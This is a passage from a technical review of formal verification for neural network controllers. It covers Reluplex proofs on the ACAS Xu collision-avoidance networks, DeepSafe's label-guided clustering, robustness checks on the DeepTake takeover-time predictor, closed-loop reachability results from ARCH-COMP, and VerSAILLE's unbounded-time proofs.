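In words, the network always advises some turn. The intruder is between about 460 and 550 metres away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in under a second, so the property covers only the very end of a head-on encounter. It is convenient to check because a counterexample would need the COC score to be no higher than each of the other four, a list of inequalities that one search can cover. Reluplex proved φ₃ for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, in just under eight hours in total.

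Property φ₁ concerns a distant and much slower intruder:

for all x with ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, f_COC(x) ≤ 1500.

When the intruder is at least 17 km away, "clear of conflict" should get a low score (lower is better). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about four and a half days.

| Property | Situation and required output | Outcome | Total hours |
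|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | distant, much slower intruder: COC score at most 1500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| φ₂ | same situation: COC is not the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| φ₃ | intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| φ₄ | slower intruder ahead, moving away: not COC | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| φ₅ | near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 |
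| φ₆ | intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 proved | 50.1 |
| φ₇ | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| φ₈ | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 refuted | 11.1 |
| φ₉ | nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 proved | 27.7 |
| φ₁₀ | far-away intruder: COC | 1 proved | 5.5 |

The hours exclude the runs that timed out. The rows add up to 130 proofs, 36 refutations, 5 timeouts and about ten days of computing.

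The refutations of φ₂ and φ₈ led to opposite conclusions. For φ₂, the verifier found inputs on which COC was ranked the worst of the five advisories even though the intruder was distant and slow. This happened on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that it was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 are for situations in which that advisory was a turn, so it was the property that needed correcting.

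For φ₈, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown this fault, but Reluplex gave the developers an exact input that produced it. They planned to retrain the network.

Retraining changes a network's weights, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply. This was a serious objection in 2017, when a small correction could require days of repeated verification. It is much weaker now that verification is faster. The ACAS Xu benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues uses the same ten properties that Reluplex was tested on, and the leading tools now solve the five problems on which Reluplex timed out, with most problems in the benchmark taking only seconds. A developer could therefore recheck all ten properties after every round of training, much as programmers rerun tests after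 changing code.

These ten properties still leave most situations uncovered. Six of them concern a single network each, and φ₃ and φ₄ cover only a narrow band of distances and directions. The exception is φ₇, which covers almost every encounter for its network: any direction, any heading, any distance up to 18.5 km and any drone speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. It was also the only property for which Reluplex returned no answer at all.

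### Robustness around single points

Someone has to think of each such property and write it down. Local robustness avoids this, because the same formula applies at any input point. Katz and colleagues picked five arbitrary points for one ACAS Xu network and tested each with five values of δ, letting all five input variables shift by up to δ at once. The results for three of the points were as follows.

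| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |

At point 1, the smallest δ at which the advisory can change is between 0.025 and 0.05. At point 5, the advisory stays the same for every δ up to 0.1, but that proof took four hours, compared with six seconds for the smallest region. An engineer can find the limit at any point as precisely as necessary by repeatedly halving the gap between the largest δ with a proof and the smallest δ with a counterexample.

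A table like this describes only five points, but an encounter may occur anywhere. One remedy would be global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs. To check it, the verifier runs two copies of the network on inputs at most δ apart and searches for a pair whose scores differ by more than some tolerance ε. This is harder than checking robustness at a single point, because it doubles the number of ReLUs and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. Katz and colleagues managed it only on small networks.

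Requiring the same advisory for every pair of nearby inputs would not help either, since no useful classifier could satisfy that requirement. Any network that advises a left turn in some situations and a right turn in others must switch somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close. The requirement should apply only within regions where one advisory is right, but those regions are difficult to find.

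### Letting the data choose the regions

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the training data to find regions where every input should have the same label. It assumes that if many inputs with the same correct label lie close together, any other input among them should have that label too. The method starts from k-means, a standard way to sort points into k groups. K-means places k centres at random, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

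Ordinary k-means ignores labels and will happily put a left turn and a right turn in the same group. The label-guided version keeps dividing until that no longer happens:

1. Set k to the number of different labels and run k-means on all the labelled inputs.
2. If a group contains more than one label, run k-means again inside it, with k set to the number of labels it contains.
3. Repeat until every group has a single label.
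4. For each group, compute the centre c and the average distance r of its points from c. The region to verify is everything within r of c.

Using the average distance instead of the largest shrinks each region, which keeps it away from the edges of its group, where the label is less certain. Gopinath and colleagues also rank the groups by density, the number of points divided by r, and verify the densest first.

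For example, suppose there is one input, and drivers with the values 1, 2 and 3 are fast while drivers with the values 4, 9 and 10 are slow. The first run, with k = 2, gives the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {9, 10}. The first group is mixed, so it splits into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The group {3, 4} is still mixed, so it splits into {3} and {4}. Two regions are now ready for the verifier, from 1 to 2 and from 9 to 10. No region covers the gap between 4 and 9, where there are no data. The points 3 and 4 are each alone in a region with a radius of zero. Single-point regions therefore tend to appear where classes meet, which is also where a classifier is most likely to go wrong.

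For each region with label l, the verifier takes every other label l′ in turn and searches for an input x in the region with

score of l′ at x ≥ score of l at x,

where a higher score now means greater confidence. If there is no such input, the network never assigns l′ anywhere in the region. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. It is useful when some mistakes are much worse than others. They give the example of a traffic light, where reading green as red or red as green would be far more serious than reading green as yellow. A region that is safe against every other label is completely safe, in the sense that the network gives it a single label. The search begins with the label that comes second at the centre of the region, because that one is the most likely to produce a counterexample.

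They tried the method on one of the ACAS Xu networks, for which they had 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 groups with more than one point and 146 with a single point. They then ran Reluplex on the 40 densest groups, with a limit of 12 hours each.

| Result | Regions |
|---|---|
| Safe against every other advisory | 18 |
| Safe against some advisories, timed out on the rest | 9 |
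| Timed out on all | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The breakdown accounts for 36 of the 40 regions. These regions were the most likely to have consistent labels, and they are about half a percent of all the groups, so the results are weak evidence of how robust the network is as a whole.

The developers of the networks advised that a counterexample was likely to be a real error only if its ψ, v_own and v_int matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore searched the six regions with counterexamples again, holding these three values fixed, and found counterexamples in four of them. In one counterexample, the network's advisory was a strong left turn instead of a strong right. The experts confirmed that these were valid errors but regarded them as small or borderline cases of little importance.

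The method did much worse on a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. All ten regions that Gopinath and colleagues checked contained counterexamples. This fits the argument that proofs are most useful for small control networks, although image classifiers are also known to be far easier to fool.

The size of a region also depends on how one measures distance. For ACAS Xu, k-means used straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot encode because it involves squares. Reluplex instead checked the inputs whose shifts from the centre add up to at most r. These all lie inside the ball that k-means produced, so any counterexample is in the region, but a proof covers only the smaller set. With five inputs, that set fills about 5% of the ball's volume, but with 21 inputs, as in DeepTake, it would fill about three trillionths. "Verified with radius r" can therefore describe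 regions of very different sizes for the same r.

### Properties for a takeover-time predictor

Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian applied these ideas to a network that predicts takeover time. Păsăreanu had worked on DeepSafe and Pakdamanian on DeepTake. The errors of such a network are clearly unequal in cost, which makes targeted robustness a natural property to check. Let x₀ be the data of a driver whom the network labels "fast". The network never labels this driver "slow" within distance δ if

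for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, f_fast(x) > f_slow(x).

The network may still switch to "medium" in that region. The reverse property, that a slow driver is never labelled "fast", is probably more important for safety. Mistaking a slow driver for a fast one could leave the driver without enough time, whereas the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessarily early warning.

The inequality is slightly stricter than it needs to be. If the scores at some input are 2 for fast, 5 for medium and 3 for slow, the network's output is "medium", but the input still counts as a counterexample because slow scores higher than fast. An engineer who only wants to exclude the answer "slow" can remove this false alarm by adding one linear inequality to the same search, requiring slow to also score at least as high as medium.

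Another property, sensitivity, concerns one feature at a time. The network is insensitive to feature i at x₀, within δ, if its answer stays the same when that feature moves by up to δ in either direction and all the others stay fixed. The asymmetric form uses separate limits, a for decreases and b for increases:

for all t with −a ≤ t ≤ b, the network gives x₀ + t·eᵢ the same class as x₀,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The two limits can be very different. Imagine that a prediction survives moving the hazard 20 metres further away but changes if the hazard is 3 metres nearer. A symmetric test would report only that the limit is 3 metres. The asymmetric one also tells the engineer which direction matters.

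Sensitivity is easy to compute exactly on a network of this size, because changing a single feature traces a straight line through the input space. The 23 units in DeepTake's first hidden layer can divide that line into at most 24 linear pieces. Each of the 14 units in the next layer can switch at most once within each piece, and each of the 8 units in the last layer can switch at most once within each of the resulting smaller pieces. The network therefore has at most 24 × 15 × 9 = 3,240 pieces along the line, and a program can check them all almost instantly.

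The weakness of sensitivity is that features can matter in combination. Suppose the lead of "fast" over "slow" is

0.05 − max(0, a + b − 0.1),

where a and b are now the shifts in two features. If either one moves by 0.1 alone, the lead remains 0.05. If both do, it becomes −0.05 and the answer changes. A list of sensitive features can help engineers decide which sensors need to be most accurate, but it cannot replace a robustness proof in which all the features move together.

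Such a proof raises a different problem with human data because some combinations of features are impossible. Pakdamanian and colleagues list gender as a feature with two values and the secondary task as one with four. A region in which every input can vary freely includes values between these, which cannot occur in the data. The lane measurements also depend on each other. The simulated lane was 3.5 metres wide, so when the distance to its right edge grows, the distance to its left edge must shrink. If both can grow by 30 centimetres, the region includes measurements that are impossible in that lane.

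Impossible inputs can prevent a proof, because the verifier may return a counterexample that could never occur. If the proof succeeds anyway, it is still valid and covers more inputs than it needs to. The ACAS Xu experts' advice to hold three inputs fixed addressed the same problem. For the takeover predictor, an engineer could fix the driver's gender and task, and add an equation that keeps the sum of the two lane distances constant. Verifiers for ReLU networks can handle linear conditions like these.

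The choice of δ also needs care. One of DeepTake's heart-rate features, the standard deviation of the interval between beats, runs from 45 to 75 milliseconds, so a δ of 0.1 is 3 milliseconds. The verifier cannot determine whether that margin is generous, because that depends on how precisely a smartwatch can measure this feature.

### Results on the takeover predictor

The Safe-SCAD team used label-guided k-means to divide the training data into single-class regions and checked them with Marabou. They started with k = 150, whereas Gopinath and colleagues started with k equal to the number of labels. A larger starting k produces smaller, more compact groups, which probably helps when the classes overlap. Marabou had a five-minute limit for each region, so one computer could check at least 288 regions a day.

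| | Earlier clustering | Improved clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a single data point | more than 9,000 | 5,917 |
| Regions with a verified radius of zero | 464 | 116 |

The verified radius of a region is the largest distance from its centre for which the verifier can prove that the class stays the same. A radius of zero means the verifier proved nothing beyond the centre. This can happen because the network gives the wrong class at the centre, because there are counterexamples very close to it, or because the verifier reaches its five-minute limit. Only the first two are problems with the network. Since there are thousands of single-point regions, the count of 116 must either leave them out or assign them a radius by some other rule.

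Both numbers improved because better clustering draws regions that are easier to verify, not because the network became more robust. Clustering can do this without any change in the network's behaviour. The fall from 464 to 116 shows that the method improved, because the team could make some positive statement about more of the data. It does not show how large the other regions are, since a radius just above zero would count as a success.

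Clustering the takeover data left 5,917 points in regions of their own, compared with only 146 of more than 2.6 million points on ACAS Xu. An algorithm computed the table that supplies the ACAS Xu labels, so neighbouring situations nearly always have the same best advisory. Takeover times come from people, and two drivers with almost identical gaze, pulse and speed may respond seconds apart. The same driver may also be fast one time and slow the next. The clustering then has to keep dividing until it isolates individual points. Some of this variation may be sensor noise, and some may mean that the features do not contain enough information to predict the response. In either case, the method produces no region to verify around thousands of data points, and better verifiers would not change that.

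The number is also large compared with the study behind it. Pakdamanian and colleagues kept data from 17 participants, who each went through 45 takeover situations, for a total of 765. If the verified network used the same data, the points in the clustering cannot each be a whole takeover. They may be separate readings from the ten seconds before a request, or synthetic examples like those Pakdamanian and colleagues generated to balance the classes. The many points in a region could then come from one person during a few seconds of one drive. The proof for that region would still be correct, but the number of points would be a poor measure of how many drivers the region covers.

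It is also unclear whether the verified network is the published DeepTake. Most likely they are different networks from the same simulator study, perhaps an earlier and a later version. The feature names in the project's report differ from the 21 that Pakdamanian and colleagues list, and the verified network labels drivers from "fast" to "slow", while DeepTake's classes are low, medium and high. However, the University of York says the formal analysis was applied to the neural network that the project developed, which suggests that they are the same.

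A proof applies to one particular set of weights. Two networks with the same layers and the same training data can still give different outputs for inputs between the data points, and a region that is safe for one may contain a counterexample for the other. Any of the verified regions may therefore fail to hold for the network with the reported accuracy of 93%. Pakdamanian and colleagues have released DeepTake's code, so someone could train the network, fix its weights and run the same analysis on it.

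## The view that the whole control loop must be verified

When a network steers one aircraft to avoid another, whether a turn command is safe depends on where both aircraft are ten seconds later, and by then the network has issued ten more commands. Supporters of closed-loop verification therefore want to verify the network together with the machine it steers. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) point out that analysing a network in isolation does not immediately show that the entire system is safe.

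### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

The ACAS Xu networks are the best evidence for this view, because Katz and colleagues had already proved many open-loop properties of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, connected the networks to a model of two aircraft and looked for near mid-air collisions, which they defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

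Bak and Tran searched backwards from all possible collisions. They computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept the states in which the networks would have issued the necessary advisory, and repeated this until no states remained or the path reached the edge of the system's range, 18.5 km away. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the networks can be checked by running them on each one, without analysing their layers.

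The search usually found a collision in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the paths without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the intruder was chasing the drone, which was already moving out of its path when the network commanded a turn that brought it back. Without collision avoidance, the two would have missed each other.

In another case, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause. A local robustness proof would not reveal it, because the two inputs are numerically far apart.

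Random simulation does poorly on such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were converging vertically. Most batches of the second kind contained no collisions, which would have made the system appear safe.

They did prove that no collision occurs when the drone's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers the networks with the rounding step added, so it would apply to an aircraft only if its software rounded the inputs in the same way. With the original networks, a collision again occurred at 964 feet per second.

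### Reachability analysis

Most closed-loop tools work forwards. They try to prove a claim of the form

for every starting state x(0) in X₀ and every time t from 0 to T, x(t) is safe.

The tools compute a reachable set, meaning all the states the system can enter from X₀. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so they use a larger one that contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe up to time T.

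A digital controller normally works at a fixed rhythm. It reads the state, issues a command, and repeats that command until the next reading. The analysis follows the same rhythm:

1. Take the current set of states, beginning with X₀.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole set, for example by bound propagation.
3. Push the set through the plant model for one control period, allowing any command within those bounds. The result must contain every state the system can enter during the period.
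4. Check whether the result overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Repeat from the set at the end of the period.

The 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* calls the resulting chain of sets a "forward reachable tube". For plants that move continuously, many tools represent each set by a Taylor model, a polynomial approximation with a bound on its error.

A toy cruise controller shows what can go wrong. Let x be how many metres too close the car is to the one ahead, with a crash at x = 12. Once a second, the network computes

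u = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x),

and x becomes x + u. The network's output is always −0.5x, so each command halves the error. Suppose the car starts between 0 and 8 metres too close, and the tool uses plain intervals.

| Second | True range of x | Bounds on the last command u | Computed range of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | – | 0 to 8 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | −4 to 0 | −4 to 8 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 to 2 | −8 to 10 |
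| 3 | 0 to 1 | −5 to 4 | −13 to 14 |

After three seconds the car is within a metre of its proper place, but the tool can no longer rule out a crash. At every step, the tool adds the largest x to the largest u, although the network outputs its largest u only when x is smallest. Each step also starts from the previous step's inflated range, so the computed range grows by half each second while the true range shrinks by half. Early closed-loop methods often had this problem, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

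Splitting the starting set helps because a narrower piece allows fewer impossible combinations. The tool can rule out a crash for two seconds with one piece, four seconds with two pieces, six seconds with four, and seven seconds with eight. The gain is small, and the computation required grows quickly when the state has more variables.

A better remedy is to keep track of how u depends on x. A tool that records u = −0.5x, instead of only the range of u, computes x + u = 0.5x and gets the true range every time. Ivanov and colleagues did something similar when they treated the network and the plant as a single system. On a cruise-control problem, their tool, Verisig, computed much smaller sets than NNV, which handled the network and the plant in turn. Tracking every dependence can be slow, however. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared several tools, including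 their own, CLIPPER, on a model of a small steered vehicle. OVERTVerify, which encodes both the network and the plant as a mixed-integer program, took four and a half hours. CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79.

The shape of the sets matters too. If a square of possible positions turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If a tool draws a new box after each such turn, the box is 32 times too wide after ten turns. Akinwande and colleagues think this "wrapping" error is why CORA, whose sets can tilt, did better than CLIPPER on vehicles that change heading. CLIPPER compensates by splitting the set of states into more pieces. It can split at a later moment as well as at the start, and in two tests with 96 pieces this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only at the start.

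### What the tools could verify in 2026

ARCH-COMP is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP, although its organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes this year's results for neural network controllers. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, far below the maximums in VNN-COMP. With 45 hidden units, DeepTake would be among the smaller ARCH-COMP networks if it had fewer inputs.

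The table shows the number of variables in the plant's state and the time in seconds that each tool took to prove the property. A dash means that the tool has no result for the problem.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
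| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | – | – | not proved |

In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car starts at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres behind a slightly faster one, which then brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must satisfy

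gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v,

where v is the following car's speed. At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 metres. All four tools proved this, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. But at the end of the five seconds the car in front is still travelling at roughly 23 m/s and still braking. The proof does not cover what happens when it stops.

The quadrotor must climb to a height of about one metre and hold it, from any starting position and velocity within 0.4 of zero in each direction. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only when the starting range was a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. The result also depends on how one models time. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with jumps of one control period, none of the six tools they compared, including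 CORA, could prove the property.

The docking problem has remained unsolved for another year, although its plant is simple and simulations suggest that the controller works. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which falls as the spacecraft approaches its target and is the only nonlinear specification in the set. CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", in their words, while JuliaReach succeeds if the range of starting velocities is halved.

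A high control frequency also makes verification harder, probably because the error can grow with every command. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller balances a stick on a moving cart, issuing a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 commands. Only CORA proved anything about it, and only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions.

Some of the time verification takes is due to how the network was trained, and designers can avoid it. In the navigation benchmark, where a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, two controllers of identical size were trained differently, one in the ordinary way on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

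### VerticalCAS and the modelled pilot

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system like ACAS Xu, but it issues advisories to climb or descend rather than to turn. The ARCH-COMP version has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 units each. Every second, the network for the previous advisory receives the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and selects one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb".

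For most advisories, the model lets the pilot choose among three accelerations. A pilot told to stop descending, for example, may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The specification requires the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude at the end of each of the first ten seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses. Tools that cannot analyse every choice may assume either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

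| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration and agrees on those four verdicts. Only the pilot differs in the second row, where the networks, starting positions and specification are the same.

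Suppose the networks' output from the first second is an instruction to stop descending, which is consistent with all the verdicts. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the other aircraft is 129 feet below it, the closest starting position in the benchmark.

| Second | Separation with 7g/24 (ft) | Separation with g/4 (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | 129.0 |
| 1 | 111.2 | 110.5 |
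| 2 | 102.8 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 103.8 | 97.7 |

The first pilot clears the limit by less than three feet, while the second, who pulls about 14% less hard, falls short of it by just over two feet. Analyzing the networks alone could not distinguish these cases, because the advisories may well be identical in both.

A "falsified" result means only that the aircraft are at similar altitudes with at least 15 seconds left to separate, because they start 25 seconds apart horizontally and the check covers only the first ten seconds. A "verified" result falls short of a full proof because it covers only a pilot who picks the worst acceleration at each step. That pilot may not be the worst overall, since a different response now can change the next advisory. A full proof would have to follow every combination of choices.

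The single-pendulum benchmark is sensitive to an even smaller change. A stick starts out leaning 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, and between 0.5 and 1 second later it must lean by no more than 1 radian. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the command changes continuously. Under that assumption the property is false, because from one corner of the starting set the stick is still leaning too far after half a second. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had noted the disagreement a year earlier. Akinwande and colleagues found that the property also fails when the stick's motion is modelled in steps of 0.05 seconds. Each tool is correct under its own timing assumptions, but the margin is too thin for the property to hold under all of them.

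### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable tube ends at time T, and errors accumulate along it, so a large T requires a lot of computation. But a car should be safe however long the trip lasts. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit with VerSAILLE ("Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes").

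Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. Its central expression, [α]ψ, means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. For a controlled machine, the claim to prove is

start → [(control; plant)*] safe,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". The control part is usually a control envelope, which is a rule stating which actions are permitted in each state without choosing among them. As Prebet and colleagues explain, a proof about an envelope covers a whole family of controllers at once.

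Cruise control makes a good example. Let p be the gap to the car ahead, w the speed at which it is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. Stopping the approach takes w²/(2B) metres, so the car can still avoid a crash as long as

p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B).

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a only if, after a full control period of T seconds, the remaining gap would still exceed the braking distance:

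p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B).

A further condition rules out a collision within the period. If B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the braking distance is 10 metres. With a gap of 11.2 metres, holding the speed for one period leaves 10.2 metres and is permitted. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 10.19 metres but increases the braking distance to 10.4 metres, so it is outside the envelope.

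The proof then works by induction. The condition p ≥ w²/(2B) holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it, so it holds after any number of periods. Such a condition is called an invariant, and this one rules out a crash. The argument treats each period separately, so nothing accumulates from one period to the next.

It remains to show that the network stays inside the envelope. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that decides, for any state and action, whether the action is permitted. VerSAILLE then asks a verifier to prove that

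for every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

This is an open-loop property, but it comes from a closed-loop proof. If a sound verifier proves it, the network keeps the system safe indefinitely in the model.

The formula contains squares, which ordinary verifiers for ReLU networks cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic, that encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the problem into linear ones. A counterexample reported by a verifier may violate only the straight-line version, so Mosaic checks it exactly against the original formula. Around the counterexample, the network is a single linear function, so the exact problem has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, and networks used for control have few inputs.

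In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control study, the larger of two networks had four layers of 64 units. It violated the envelope on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these errors led to crashes in simulation. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. After two such rounds, the network was provably safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. Checking it took between 70 and 277 seconds, depending on how finely Mosaic approximated the curves.

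They also ran four closed-loop tools on the problem, with only 0.009% of the states to cover. NNV proved safety for 0.1 seconds after 711 seconds of computing, and the other three produced no result. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since such tools are designed for small starting sets and short horizons, and CORA and JuliaReach now handle the ARCH-COMP cruise controller in seconds. A more serious problem is that the plant model sets both the strongest braking and the strongest acceleration to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, which no road car can achieve. The study shows that the method works, but a carmaker would have to repeat it with realistic limits.

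The aviation study used larger VerticalCAS networks than those in ARCH-COMP, with six layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier work on collision avoidance and covered every altitude difference up to 8,000 feet and every climb rate up to 100 feet per second, for an intruder in level flight. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the system told a pilot who was already climbing on its advice to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The study leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, so even the two positive results do not cover everything the system can tell a pilot.

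A third study concerned an airship that must avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained controller flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, and the team expected it to be safe or nearly so. When they verified it, they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Only certain sequences of gusts led to a crash, and random wind almost never produced them.

The main drawback of this approach is that someone must first find and prove an envelope. For collision avoidance and the airship, the literature already contained suitable safety results. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes how to compute envelopes numerically and then prove them in differential dynamic logic. Barrier certificates can also establish safety for unlimited time. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that separates safe from unsafe states and whose boundary the system cannot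 cross. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, places VerSAILLE alongside this work. When Teuber and colleagues reviewed barrier certificates for continuous time, verification had not progressed beyond simple linear controllers.

### The dependence on a plant model

The obvious objection to this view is that a closed-loop proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine. The models of the pilot in VerticalCAS, the timing of the pendulum's controller and the brakes of the simulated car all support this objection. A proof about the network alone does not depend on such a model.

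That advantage is smaller than it looks, because whoever wrote the property that a drone must turn when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead already relied on an unwritten model, however rough, of how aircraft move and when a turn would come too late. VerSAILLE derives the property from written equations. If the equations are wrong, the property may be wrong too, but others can examine them and find out why.

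The objection also applies much more strongly to proofs than to refutations. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with commands and an intruder that never manoeuvres, and the networks still steered the drone into a collision. Sensor noise and slow pilots are unlikely to make such a system safe. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be worth far less, because its user would have to show that the real aircraft meets those assumptions.

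A model can be inexact as long as it includes everything the machine might do. The cruise-control envelope allows the controller to act at any interval up to T, and the airship model allows any gust within a limit. A proof that covers such wide ranges can hold even when much about the machine is unknown. But wider ranges also allow more ways to fail, and if they are too wide, the property becomes false. For example, no collision-avoidance network is safe if the pilot may ignore every advisory. The modeller has to choose the limits, and only measurements of the real system, as in the racing-car experiments, can show whether they are right.

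The driver is the hardest part of the loop to model for a takeover predictor. The pilots in VerticalCAS respond instantly and choose from at most three accelerations. Real drivers vary far more, and some may not respond at all. A model that included all of them would contain drivers for whom no warning comes early enough, so even a perfect prediction could not make their handovers safe. An unconditional closed-loop proof for DeepTake is therefore impossible unless the car can protect a driver who never takes over. The alternatives are to assume a maximum response time or, as Calinescu and colleagues do, to calculate the probability of a bad outcome.

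## The view that verification results are evidence for a run-time safety system

No equations describe a driver exactly enough for an unconditional closed-loop proof, but verification can still help a car that has to hand control to a driver. Ordinary software in the car decides when to alert the driver, and it can use verification results to determine how far to rely on the network's latest prediction. Radu Calinescu, Corina Păsăreanu, Lu Feng and their colleagues built a prototype based on this idea in the Safe-SCAD project. According to the University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, its controller should react confidently to trustworthy predictions and conservatively to the rest.

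*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) gives two other reasons for this approach. The first is that robustness proofs cannot establish properties of a whole system, and the second is that closed-loop verification of the actual network becomes extremely computationally intensive when the network is large. The second reason hardly applies to DeepTake, which has about a thousand weights and biases. For a takeover predictor, the driver's unpredictability seems the better reason for the approach.

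### The Safe-SCAD loop

The system repeats four steps for as long as the car drives itself:

1. **Monitor.** Eye-tracking glasses record the driver's gaze, a smartwatch measures heart rate and sweating, and the car supplies its speed, lane position, and steering and pedal angles.
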